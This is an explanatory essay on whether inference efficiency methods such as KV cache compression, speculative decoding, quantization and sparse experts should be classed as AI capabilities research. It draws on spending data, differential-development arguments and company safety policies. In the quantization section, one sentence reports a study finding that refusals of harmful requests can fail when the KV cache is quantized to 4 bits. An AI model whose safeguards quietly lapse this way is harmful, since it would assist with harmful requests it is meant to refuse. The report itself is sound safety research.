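# Should Inference Efficiency Research Count as Capabilities Research?

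## What inference efficiency research is and what depends on its classification

Inference efficiency research aims to make a trained AI model cheaper or faster to run while keeping its answers about as good. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text, use a small model to draft text for a large one to check, store numbers with fewer bits, or design models so that each step uses only some of the parameters.

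People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI disagree about how to classify inference efficiency research. Many of them want safety to advance faster than dangerous abilities, so they divide research into safety and capabilities, where "capabilities" means work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Efficiency research is hard to place in that division because halving the cost of running a model gives it no new abilities but lets its owner run twice as many copies for the same money.

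### Tokens, prefill and decode

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, so it is also a natural unit of cost. In training, a developer runs an enormous number of tokens through the model and adjusts its parameters to improve its output. Training happens roughly once per model, while inference happens every time someone uses it.

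*The Five Eras of KVCache* (Zhang, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the keys and values of the tokens before it. The KV cache stores these keys and values so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

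Without the cache, a model given a 1,000-token prompt would have to reprocess all the text so far for every token it wrote. For a 200-token answer, it would process 1,000 tokens to write the first token, 1,001 to write the second, and so on, for a total of about 220,000. With the cache, it processes each token once, about 1,200 in all.

The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill handles many tokens together, so its speed depends on how much arithmetic the chip can do. Decode produces one token per pass, and the chip has to fetch parameters and cached results from memory each time, so decode speed depends on how fast the data can move. Momento's *Disaggregation Makes KV Cache a System Primitive*, a blog post from an infrastructure company, argues for running the phases on separate hardware because of this difference. The difference also means that an efficiency method may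 help one phase and do little for the other, depending on whether it saves arithmetic or memory traffic.

### Why running costs matter as much as training costs

Running models is now one of the AI industry's largest expenses. Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* lists 2025 spending of about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, which leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of serving customers. Both spending figures are rough because they rest on the company's projections from late in the year.

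The comparison probably understates spending on inference relative to training, because the training figure covers research and development in general. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final runs that produce released models make up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic is similar, it spent more in 2025 on running its models than on the final runs that produced them.

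Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* offers an explanation for why the two bills are so close. A developer can improve results by using more computation either to train a model or to run it, and can trade one for the other. If a tenfold increase in either gives the same improvement, quality depends on the product of the two, and the cheapest way to reach a given product is to spend equally on both. For example, four units of each give a product of sixteen for a total of eight units, while sixteen units of one and one unit of the other give the same product for a total of seventeen. Real trade-offs are not this simple, but a developer who neglected either side would be wasting money.

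Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. That total does not separate training from inference. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss primarily on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth. A company that is renting expensive chips while lowering its prices has a strong reason to pay for methods that get more tokens out of each chip, however people in AI safety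 classify them.

### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing the development of dangerous technologies while speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He argued that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. But people can affect how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for instance, they could speed up work on vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons.

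Bostrom also considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally, and judged them neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them first. Cheaper inference seems to fit that category, since everyone gets cheaper tokens, but no one can apply the principle to a technology without first deciding what the danger is. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence in a list of technologies worth promoting, arguing that it could help with other risks and that its own dangers would have to be faced eventually. Many people who now invoke the principle want to slow the development of superintelligence.

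Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the idea for governments, funders and companies. On their definition, it means looking for ways to change the relative timing of innovations so as to reduce a specific risk across a whole portfolio of technologies. An actor might delay technologies that increase the risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it: defences, safety technologies that make the risky thing less harmful, and substitutes that replace it. They attach two conditions. Somebody has to be able to foresee a technology's effects, and somebody has to be able to alter its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. (In a later version of the argument, Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, changed the name but kept the conditions.)

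The condition about timing is the more doubtful one for inference efficiency. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg found that historical attempts to ban or restrict technologies tend to fail when the technology is easy to develop in small, cheap settings, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. Efficiency methods fit all three descriptions. They are largely mathematics and code, and the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed in large part because code spreads so easily. Sandberg adds that research is more sensitive to restriction than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work in the open and depend on funding and prestige. So people applying the principle here have little hope of stopping the work, but they can choose what to do themselves and may influence their colleagues.

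### Capabilities externalities

Within AI research, the principle usually appears as a worry about side effects. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe two ways to improve a model's score on a safety measure. A researcher can raise that score alone, or make the model more capable in general so that the safety score rises too. The gain in general ability from the second approach is a capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the effect of such gains on overall safety unclear, rather than bad, because a more capable model may avoid some failures and cause others. They advise safety researchers to avoid these externalities where they can, partly because many others already work on capabilities.

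They use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. The description doesn't mention cost. Suppose a safety group compresses the KV cache so that it can afford to run a second model that checks everything the first one writes. The compression doesn't change accuracy, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would report no externality.

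Yet Hendrycks and Mazeika also tell researchers to check whether anyone could use a method to increase general capabilities, and their paper's appendix includes a questionnaire for this self-assessment, the X-Risk Sheet. Someone could use the resources that compression saves for longer reasoning or more attempts. So whether the same work passes the check depends on what "more capable" means, and people in this debate use the phrase in at least three ways.

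### Three meanings of "more capable"

A model's peak capability, the best it can do when cost is no limit, can rise. So can its capability at a fixed budget, the best it can do with a given amount of money or hardware. The total amount of AI work done can also increase without the models getting any better.

Suppose a model fixes software bugs, and an automatic test shows whether each fix works. Of every 100 bugs, the model cannot fix 30 no matter how often it tries, and each attempt at one of the other 70 has an independent 20% chance of success. An attempt costs $1, and the owner will spend up to $4 per bug. Four attempts fix a solvable bug with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so the model fixes about 41 bugs in 100. If someone then halves the cost of running the model, $4 buys eight attempts, the probability rises to 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the model fixes about 58 bugs in 100.

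The change leaves the model's peak capability the same, since with unlimited money it would fix 70 bugs either way. At a fixed budget, it now fixes 58 bugs instead of 41, an improvement a company would advertise as a better product. The size of the improvement depends on the test, because extra attempts help much less when there is no way to tell a good fix from a bad one.

The effect on total work depends on what people do with the savings. An owner who was content with 41 fixes can save half the money and get no extra work done. An owner who keeps spending the same amount gets twice as many attempts. If the lower cost reaches customers as a lower price and draws in new ones, the total can more than double. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2^*e* and total spending by 2^(*e* − 1). With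 *e* at 1.5, use rises to about 2.8 times its previous level and spending rises by about 40% even though each token costs half as much, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the label to AI because the cost of computing is falling, usage is growing faster, and total spending keeps climbing. That fits an elasticity above one but doesn't establish it, because models also got better over the same period, and better models would have attracted more use even at constant prices.

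Evidence from the supply side is easier to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. In such a shortage, owners are unlikely to leave freed hardware idle. Epoch AI also estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6 times. Together, these estimates imply that each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. The third kind of "more capable" is therefore already large enough to measure, although the estimates don't separate the effect of published research from that of better memory or other hardware.

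### What depends on the classification

The classification affects safety organizations most directly. A nonprofit or university group that follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice will avoid work with large capabilities externalities, or at least think hard before publishing it. If inference efficiency counts as capabilities research, that work includes a new way to compress the KV cache, even one the group invented to make a safety technique affordable. Funders face the same choice earlier, when they decide which research to support. Sandbrink and colleagues name philanthropic research funders among those who could use differential development to set priorities, and a funder who does so needs a view on how to classify efficiency research.

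Classification could also affect how companies apply their own safety policies. Under these policies, certain findings about a model or the pace of research oblige AI developers to take extra precautions. One condition in Anthropic's policy is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo quotes the company's statement to investors that it may meet this condition imminently. When AI agents do part of a laboratory's research, cheaper agents let it do more research for the same money. A company that sees efficiency only as a way to cut costs could overlook one reason it is getting closer to meeting such a condition.

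Some laws apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Halving the cost of running a finished model doesn't change that amount. This may be fine if regulators care only about peak capability, but if they care about what a person with $1,000 can get a model to do, two models trained with the same amount of computation can pose quite different risks. The same model can also become more dangerous a year after release without crossing any legal threshold.

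Anthropic classified inference efficiency work as capabilities research in 2023. The argument for doing so is that what an AI system can do in practice always depends on what its users can afford, so lowering the cost increases what it can do. Others may object that efficiency work gives a model no new abilities, makes safety measures cheaper along with everything else, and would mostly happen anyway for commercial reasons.

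## How the four main techniques cut the cost of running a model

Speculative decoding provably gives a model no new abilities, because it leaves the probability of every possible answer unchanged. It is quite doubtful that the same is true of sparse experts, which make both training and running a model cheaper, so a developer can put the savings into a larger and better model. Shrinking the KV cache or storing numbers with fewer bits often reduces accuracy somewhat, and engineers have to decide how much loss to accept.

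### Why writing text leaves chips idle

When a language model is writing for one user, the chip uses each parameter it fetches during decode for only one multiplication and one addition. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that if each parameter takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, this comes to about one operation per byte fetched. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 295 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

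Operators get around this by batching, which means processing many users' requests together so that the chip fetches each parameter once for all of them. But each user's text is different and has its own KV cache, which has to be fetched separately, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip reads.

The length of the text determines which of the two costs matters more. In a short conversation, the parameters account for most of the cost, and Singh finds that compressing the cache barely speeds up the model. The cache accounts for most of it once an agent has processed hundreds of thousands of tokens.

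### Shrinking the KV cache

Each layer has a part called attention, which lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model computes a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. For the current token it also computes a query. It compares the query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. A layer does this many times in parallel, and each parallel copy is a head. The size of the KV cache is easy to work out:

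bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. The head dimension is the length of each list. Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally uses 2 bytes per number. That comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, for each token, which is often shorter than a word. A million tokens take 328 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a conversation of that length would fill more than four of them, and the model itself takes another 140 GB.

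**Grouped-query attention** reduces the number of KV heads. In Llama-3-70B, each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of its 64 query heads had its own set, the cache would take 2.6 MB per token. The older Llama-2-13B doesn't share keys and values this way, and according to Singh its cache takes 0.82 MB per token, two and a half times as much as Llama-3-70B's, even though Llama-3-70B is more than five times larger.

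**Latent attention** replaces the keys and values with one shorter list of numbers per layer, from which the model can recover them for every head. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stores 576 numbers in each of its 60 layers. At 2 bytes each, that is 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth of Llama-3-70B's figure. The formula's factor of 2 for keys and values drops out because the same list serves for both.

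An engineer can't add either design to a finished model without training the model further, because a model that learned to use 64 sets of keys and values will not work properly with 8.

**Sparse attention** reads less of the cache. In practice, most of the attention weight falls on a small fraction of the tokens, so the model could skip the rest with little loss. But finding the important tokens would normally require reading every key, which is the work the method is supposed to avoid.

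*LOCKS* (Hwang, 2026) avoids this by dividing the cache into pages of 16 tokens and keeping a small summary of the keys on each page. The model uses the summaries to estimate which pages would receive the most attention, and reads only those. The method works on finished models without further training. On tests with texts of more than 100,000 tokens, it matched the average score of full attention while attending to about 2% of the tokens. With 512,000 tokens of context, it cut the time to generate a token from 18.0 to 10.1 milliseconds.

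LOCKS keeps the full cache and adds summaries equal to 4–10% of its size. But because the chip reads only selected pages, an operator can move the full cache to slower, cheaper memory and serve more users at once. In Hwang's tests, this raised total output to about four times that of the faster standard system.

A model can read too little to solve hard problems. When Hwang allowed a small model, Qwen3-4B, only 64 tokens per step, it solved none of the problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, even with a perfect ranking of the pages. It still solved 56% of an easier set of mathematics problems, so an evaluator who used only that set would badly underestimate the damage.

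Some older methods permanently delete tokens from the cache instead of skipping them. Singh warns that their accuracy can collapse abruptly if the answer depends on a deleted passage.

DeepSeek built sparse attention into the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In many layers, the model merges the cache entries of every few tokens into one, and a small scoring component called an indexer picks which merged entries each new token attends to. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to all of them. Every layer also keeps unmerged entries for the most recent tokens, which tend to matter most. With a million tokens of context, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. The cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a conventional design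 that uses grouped-query attention with 8 KV heads.

**Cross-layer reuse** lets several layers share the same cache entries. DeepSeek took this a long way in V4.1-Flash, which came out in September 2026 and has a main cache of only 890 bytes per token. The design that the company sets out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) accounts for the number:

- The model has 40 layers. The first two look only at recent tokens and add nothing to the main cache.
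- The next 18 layers form three groups of six. In each group, the first layer stores one entry for every two tokens and the other five reuse it. That makes 3 × ½ = 1.5 entries per token.
- The last 20 layers all share one set, with one entry per token, which brings the total to 2.5.
- Each entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, and these take 288 bytes with their scale factors. The indexer needs another 68 bytes. So the cache takes 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

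At that rate, a million tokens take less than 1 GB, compared with 328 GB for Llama-3-70B. This excludes the unmerged entries for recent tokens, which don't grow with the length of the text. V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much memory as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek reports a 437-fold reduction since its first model.

The shared entries also save arithmetic during prefill. The last 20 layers use entries computed from the output of layer 20, so most of a prompt skips the second half of the model. This nearly halves the work of reading a prompt, which especially helps agents, because they spend much of their time reading files and tool output.

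The published comparison doesn't show how much quality DeepSeek gave up for this. V4.1-Flash scores better than V4-Flash, but it is also nearly twice as large, and DeepSeek trained it on more and better data. DeepSeek reports that using 4-bit numbers in the cache reduced performance only marginally. For the sharing between layers, the results are consistent with a small loss that other improvements outweighed.

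Other cache savings don't change the model's output. Early serving systems reserved memory in large blocks and wasted 60–80% of it. Allocating memory in small pages brought the waste below 4%, according to measurements Singh cites. If many users' requests begin with the same instructions, an operator can store the keys and values for those instructions once. DeepSeek keeps its main cache entries on disk for at least 72 hours, so an agent that resumes a task doesn't have to process its whole history again.

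Engineers can also compress the cache without losing any data, as a zip program does with a file. *KVSeal* (2026) describes a system that shrinks the cache by a factor of up to 1.3. *Speculative KV coding* (2026), from Inference blog, describes a method that shrinks a cache already stored at 8 bits by a factor of about 4. A model that needs less compute reads the same prompt and predicts the large model's cache, so the system stores only what the prediction got wrong. The larger saving requires running this second model.

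### Speculative decoding

When a chip writes text for a few users, most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses some of this spare capacity. A small model quickly drafts the next few tokens, and the large model then processes the whole draft in one pass, as if it were part of a prompt. That pass takes little more time than writing a single token, because the chip fetches the parameters only once. Inference blog credits the method to a 2022 paper by Leviathan and colleagues.

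The large model has to decide which drafted tokens to keep. Call the probability that it gives to a token *x* at some position *p*(*x*), and the probability that the small model gives to the same token *q*(*x*). The small model has drawn its token according to *q*. The system then follows this rule:

1. Accept the drafted token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). If the large model likes the token at least as much as the small model does, the system always accepts it.
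2. After a rejection, throw away that token and everything drafted after it. Draw a replacement from the positive part of *p* − *q*, that is, from max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Say that the next word must be red, blue or green:

| Word | Large model (*p*) | Small model (*q*) | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
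| red | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The small model drafts "red" 70% of the time, but the large model gives it a probability of 50%. The system accepts a drafted "red" with probability 0.5/0.7, so 50% of all drafts are accepted "red"s. It always accepts "blue" and "green". It rejects the remaining 20% of drafts and replaces them with "blue" and "green" equally often, because the small model underrates each by 0.1. Each word then appears with the probability the large model gives it.

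The same thing happens with any pair of models. The chance that the system drafts *x* and accepts it is *q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which equals min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). The chance of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of those minimums over all tokens. Since the large model's probabilities add up to 1, this is also the sum of max(0, *p* − *q*) over all tokens. But that sum is exactly the number by which the system divides when it rescales the replacement distribution, so the two cancel. The chance that *x* appears as a replacement is therefore max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). Adding the two routes gives

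min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*).

If *p* is the smaller number, the first term is *p* and the second is zero. If *q* is smaller, the sum is *q* + (*p* − *q*), which is again *p*. This holds at each position given the text so far, so it also holds for whole answers.

The proof holds even if the small model drafts poorly, so poor drafts reduce speed but not the quality of the output. A developer who tested a model for dangerous behaviour without speculative decoding therefore has no reason to expect different answers after turning it on. But an operator who loosens the rule to accept more drafts loses this guarantee.

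The gain in speed depends on how often the large model accepts. Let *a* be the chance that it accepts any given drafted token, and suppose for simplicity that this is the same at every position and independent of the others. Let *g* be the number of tokens in a draft. Each pass yields at least one token, because a rejection produces a replacement. It yields at least two with probability *a*, at least three with probability *a*², and so on. If the large model accepts the entire draft, the same pass also supplies the probabilities for one further token, so the most that a pass can yield is *g* + 1. The average number of tokens per pass is

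1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*g* = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) / (1 − *a*).

With *a* = 0.8, as in the example with the colours, and drafts of four tokens, this is (1 − 0.8⁵)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. But drafting also takes time. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes 1.2 times as long as a single pass, and the real speedup is about 2.8. Each token added to the draft helps less than the one before, so drafts of eight tokens give 4.3 tokens per pass, and no draft can give more than 5.

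Speculative decoding saves time but adds arithmetic. In the example, the large model processes five tokens per pass (the last one it settled on and the four in the draft) but produces only 3.4 on average. This is worthwhile when the chip has arithmetic capacity to spare, but a chip already serving a large batch may have none. DeepSeek's drafter for V4.1-Flash therefore proposes five tokens at once and estimates the chance that each will be accepted, and a scheduler then decides how many are worth checking under the current load.

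### Quantization

Computers usually store a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces them with numbers of 8, 4 or fewer bits. The simplest method is to scale the numbers and round them. With 4 bits, a computer can store the whole numbers from −7 to 7. To store 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, it divides the largest by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides each number by the scale and rounds, which gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. To use the numbers later, the computer multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.

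No number is off by more than half the scale, which is tolerable unless one number is much larger than the others. If the first number were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1, and the other three would all round to 0. Such outliers are common in keys, so engineers give each small group of numbers its own scale. The main cache of V4.1-Flash has one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which adds half a bit per number, so 512 "4-bit" numbers take 288 bytes instead of 256.

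A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least two H100s. At 4 bits it takes up 35 GB and fits on one, with 45 GB to spare. The cache uses 328 KB per token, so the spare memory can hold roughly 137,000 tokens, or a little less in practice because the quantization scales and the calculations also use some memory.

The smaller model is also faster. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so it needs about 10 milliseconds to read the 35 GB of the 4-bit model. Two H100s that share the 140 GB version need about 21 milliseconds. The 4-bit model uses half as many chips for half as long, so each token for a single user takes a quarter of the chip time. The arithmetic doesn't necessarily get faster. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters at 4 bits, but *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips calculate with them no faster than with 8-bit numbers.

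Anyone can round the numbers in a finished model. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with the lower precision. DeepSeek did this for the 4-bit parameters in V4 and for the 4-bit cache in V4.1-Flash.

For the KV cache, progress has been hardest below 4 bits. *Kitty* (Xia, Wu and colleagues) reports that 4 bits preserve accuracy but that 2 bits often reduce it, especially when a model has to reason over a long text. *SealKV* (Balın, 2026) sets a slightly lower limit, with effectively no loss at 3 bits and above. At 2 bits it shrinks the cache by a factor of 6.6 and loses as little as 0.37 points on one model, Qwen3-14B, though other losses at 2 bits may well be larger.

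SealKV achieves this by choosing the codes for a run of numbers together to keep the total error small, instead of rounding each number separately. Because the cache grows one token at a time, the system waits until a block of tokens is complete before encoding it. It also subtracts whatever neighbouring tokens have in common and uses its few bits to encode the differences. Adding this subtraction to three older methods raised their scores by up to 32 points on a test of finding information in a text. With 64,000 tokens of context, SealKV increased the peak rate of text generation to 2.8 times that of a 16-bit cache when it used 4 bits, and to 3.4 times when it used 2.

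Below 2 bits, the choice of method matters a great deal. *StrataFlux* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3-8B, a small model, with 2-bit keys and 1-bit values. With one existing method, the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 97.2 to 28.6. With StrataFlux, which fetches more precise values for a selected sixteenth of the cache, it fell only to 93.4. But the mathematics score alone understates the loss, because the model's score on a test of handling texts of 128,000 tokens dropped from 74.1 to 60.4.

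Capability benchmarks can also miss damage to a model's safeguards. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests largely persist with an 8-bit cache but can fail at 4 bits, depending on the model.

Quantization slightly lowers a model's peak capability or, at best, leaves it unchanged. But at a fixed budget it can raise capability a lot, because the owner can afford four times as many tokens.

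### Sparse experts

In an ordinary model, every token passes through every parameter. A model with sparse experts divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A small component called the router scores every expert for the current token, picks the highest scorers, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Despite their name, the experts have no assigned subjects, such as chemistry or French. They and the router learn together during training.

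Without balancing, a router might send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others mostly unused. DeepSeek therefore gives each expert a correction that affects only the router's choice of experts. After every training step, its software adjusts the corrections based on how many tokens each expert received, which keeps the load roughly even.

V4.1-Flash has 384 experts in each of its 40 layers, and a router picks 6 of them for each token. Each layer also has one expert that processes every token. The experts contain about 545 billion of the model's 552 billion main parameters (a separate lookup table holds another 196 billion). V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token it generates. It uses 8 billion for each prompt token, because most prompt tokens skip the second half of the layers. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion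 of its 284 billion.

The quoted size of such a model may therefore be its total number of parameters or its number of active parameters, those it uses for one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number determines how much arithmetic it does. Running the model takes about 2*N* FLOP per token, where *N* is the number of active parameters, because each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition.

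Training takes about 6*N* operations per token. The model first processes the token as usual, which takes 2*N*. The training software then works backwards through the layers to find out how to reduce the error, calculating how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on its parameters. Across all layers, each of these two calculations takes about another 2*N*.

V4.1-Flash has 16 billion active parameters, so it needs about 32 billion FLOP to write a token and 96 billion to train on one. If all 552 billion parameters were active, the figures would be about 1,100 billion and 3,300 billion. Sparse experts therefore reduce both by a factor of about 35. They also keep the model's training compute, the measure used in some laws, far below what its size would suggest. These estimates leave out the work of comparing queries with keys, which can become large in long texts. DeepSeek has reduced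 that work too. When the context of V4.1-Flash grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the arithmetic per written token rises by only a quarter.

Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way. Any token might need any expert, so the operator has to keep all of them in memory. Even at 4 bits each, 552 billion parameters take up 276 GB, which is most of the memory on four H100s.

For a single user, the chip has to read only the experts that the router picks. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts. If the router spreads its choices evenly, a hundred tokens will together use about 79% of the experts in a layer, so the chip has to read most of the model. The design works better for a company with thousands of simultaneous users, whose requests can keep every expert in use, than for a hobbyist with one computer.

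Sparse experts also reduce the cost of training, so it is hard to describe them as only a saving on running costs. A developer with a fixed training budget can use them to train a model with many more parameters. The result will usually be better than a conventional model that costs the same to train, which is progress in capabilities on any of the definitions in use. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model's initial version, before the final stages of training, roughly equals V4-Pro's initial version in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. DeepSeek attributes part of this result to better training data.

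The other techniques affect training less directly, through reinforcement learning. In this late stage of training, a model generates many attempts at a task, an automatic grader scores them, and the training software makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so cheaper inference lowers the cost of this stage. DeepSeek uses its drafter here and keeps training it so that its drafts stay close to the main model's output as that model changes.

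The table sets out how the techniques differ, with the cache methods on separate rows because they have so little in common.

| Technique | Do outputs change? | Must the model be trained for it? | Does it also cheapen training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache: grouped-query attention, latent attention, cross-layer reuse | Yes, the result is a different model | Yes | Mainly reinforcement learning |
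| KV cache: sparse attention | Yes, but only slightly if the model reads enough tokens | Not always; LOCKS works on finished models | Yes, for long texts, if the developer trains with it |
| KV cache: paging, sharing and lossless compression | No | No | Only reinforcement learning |
| Speculative decoding | No, under the exact rule | No, though the drafter needs training | Only reinforcement learning |
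| Quantization | Yes; often little at 4 bits, sometimes a lot at 2 | No, but it helps | Mainly reinforcement learning, though developers can also do some training arithmetic with fewer bits |
| Sparse experts | Yes, the result is a different model | Yes | Yes, roughly in proportion to the active parameters |

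## The case for counting it as capabilities research

Hendrycks and Mazeika counted efficiency among general capabilities in 2022, and Anthropic classified it as capabilities research in 2023. Neither made an exception for methods like speculative decoding, which don't change a model's answers. Their reasons are fairly sound, but Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommended test for capabilities externalities would miss much of the research on inference efficiency.

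### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet has 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own paper. Six cover the safety-capabilities balance, which is how much the work improves safety compared with general ability. One of the six is whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including "efficiency, scalability" and "data compression" as well as reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors). A tick weakens the claim that the paper improves the balance, but doesn't by itself make the work objectionable.

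Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several existing papers, including one on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games they had helped build to show whether an AI agent behaves morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2, an early language model, would generate text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but they left the box for general goals empty because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

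So they accepted that a faster way to run a model is capabilities research, but thought that releasing this one made little difference. The objection that companies would make the same gains anyway doesn't change the classification, because it concerns how much harm the work does.

Another of their sheets covers adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. They argue that it improves safety more than capabilities, citing its higher training cost and lower accuracy. By the same reasoning, a method's lower cost ought to count toward classifying it as capabilities research.

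### Anthropic's three categories

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classes work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, along with work on better reinforcement learning algorithms. It defines capabilities research as making AI systems "generally better at any sort of task". The company's other two research areas are "alignment capabilities", which develops ways to train systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which examines whether systems really are aligned and how well those training methods work. Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities.

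Commercial value didn't determine whether Anthropic counted work as capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also made models more valuable to sell, but Anthropic defended it as safety research, partly because later safety techniques built on it. The difference seems to be that human feedback pushes a model towards particular behaviour, while cheaper inference lowers the cost of all behaviour, good or bad. Anthropic didn't specify whether "more efficient" meant cheaper to train or cheaper to run. The plain meaning covers both, though the company may have been thinking mostly of training.

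By 2026 Anthropic was more worried about the pace of progress, and its statements about efficiency had become harder to interpret. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve the capabilities of AI models. In November he proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the range of ways AI already helps to build AI. At the harmless end, Amodei puts using models to make the mathematical operations on Anthropic's chips more efficient, and he calls such uses "mundane and unremarkable".

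Anthropic has also adopted its own waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". (The wording appears in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a scathing response to the offer.) This wording doesn't settle whether the promise covers inference efficiency research. Suppose an engineer asks the new model on day three for a better way to compress the KV cache. That is capabilities research under the 2023 classification, but the engineer could reply that the compression makes an existing model cheaper to run and doesn't improve a future one, and that Amodei regards this sort of work as mundane.

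None of this contradicts the 2023 statement, which was about publishing efficiency research and did not rule out doing it. Amodei says Anthropic has used AI for this purpose for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains the benefits of publishing in terms of safety innovations that other companies can adopt, and he concedes that staying ahead of competitors "also accelerates the field". Anthropic plans to release a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would be a good place to state whether efficiency research counts as capabilities research.

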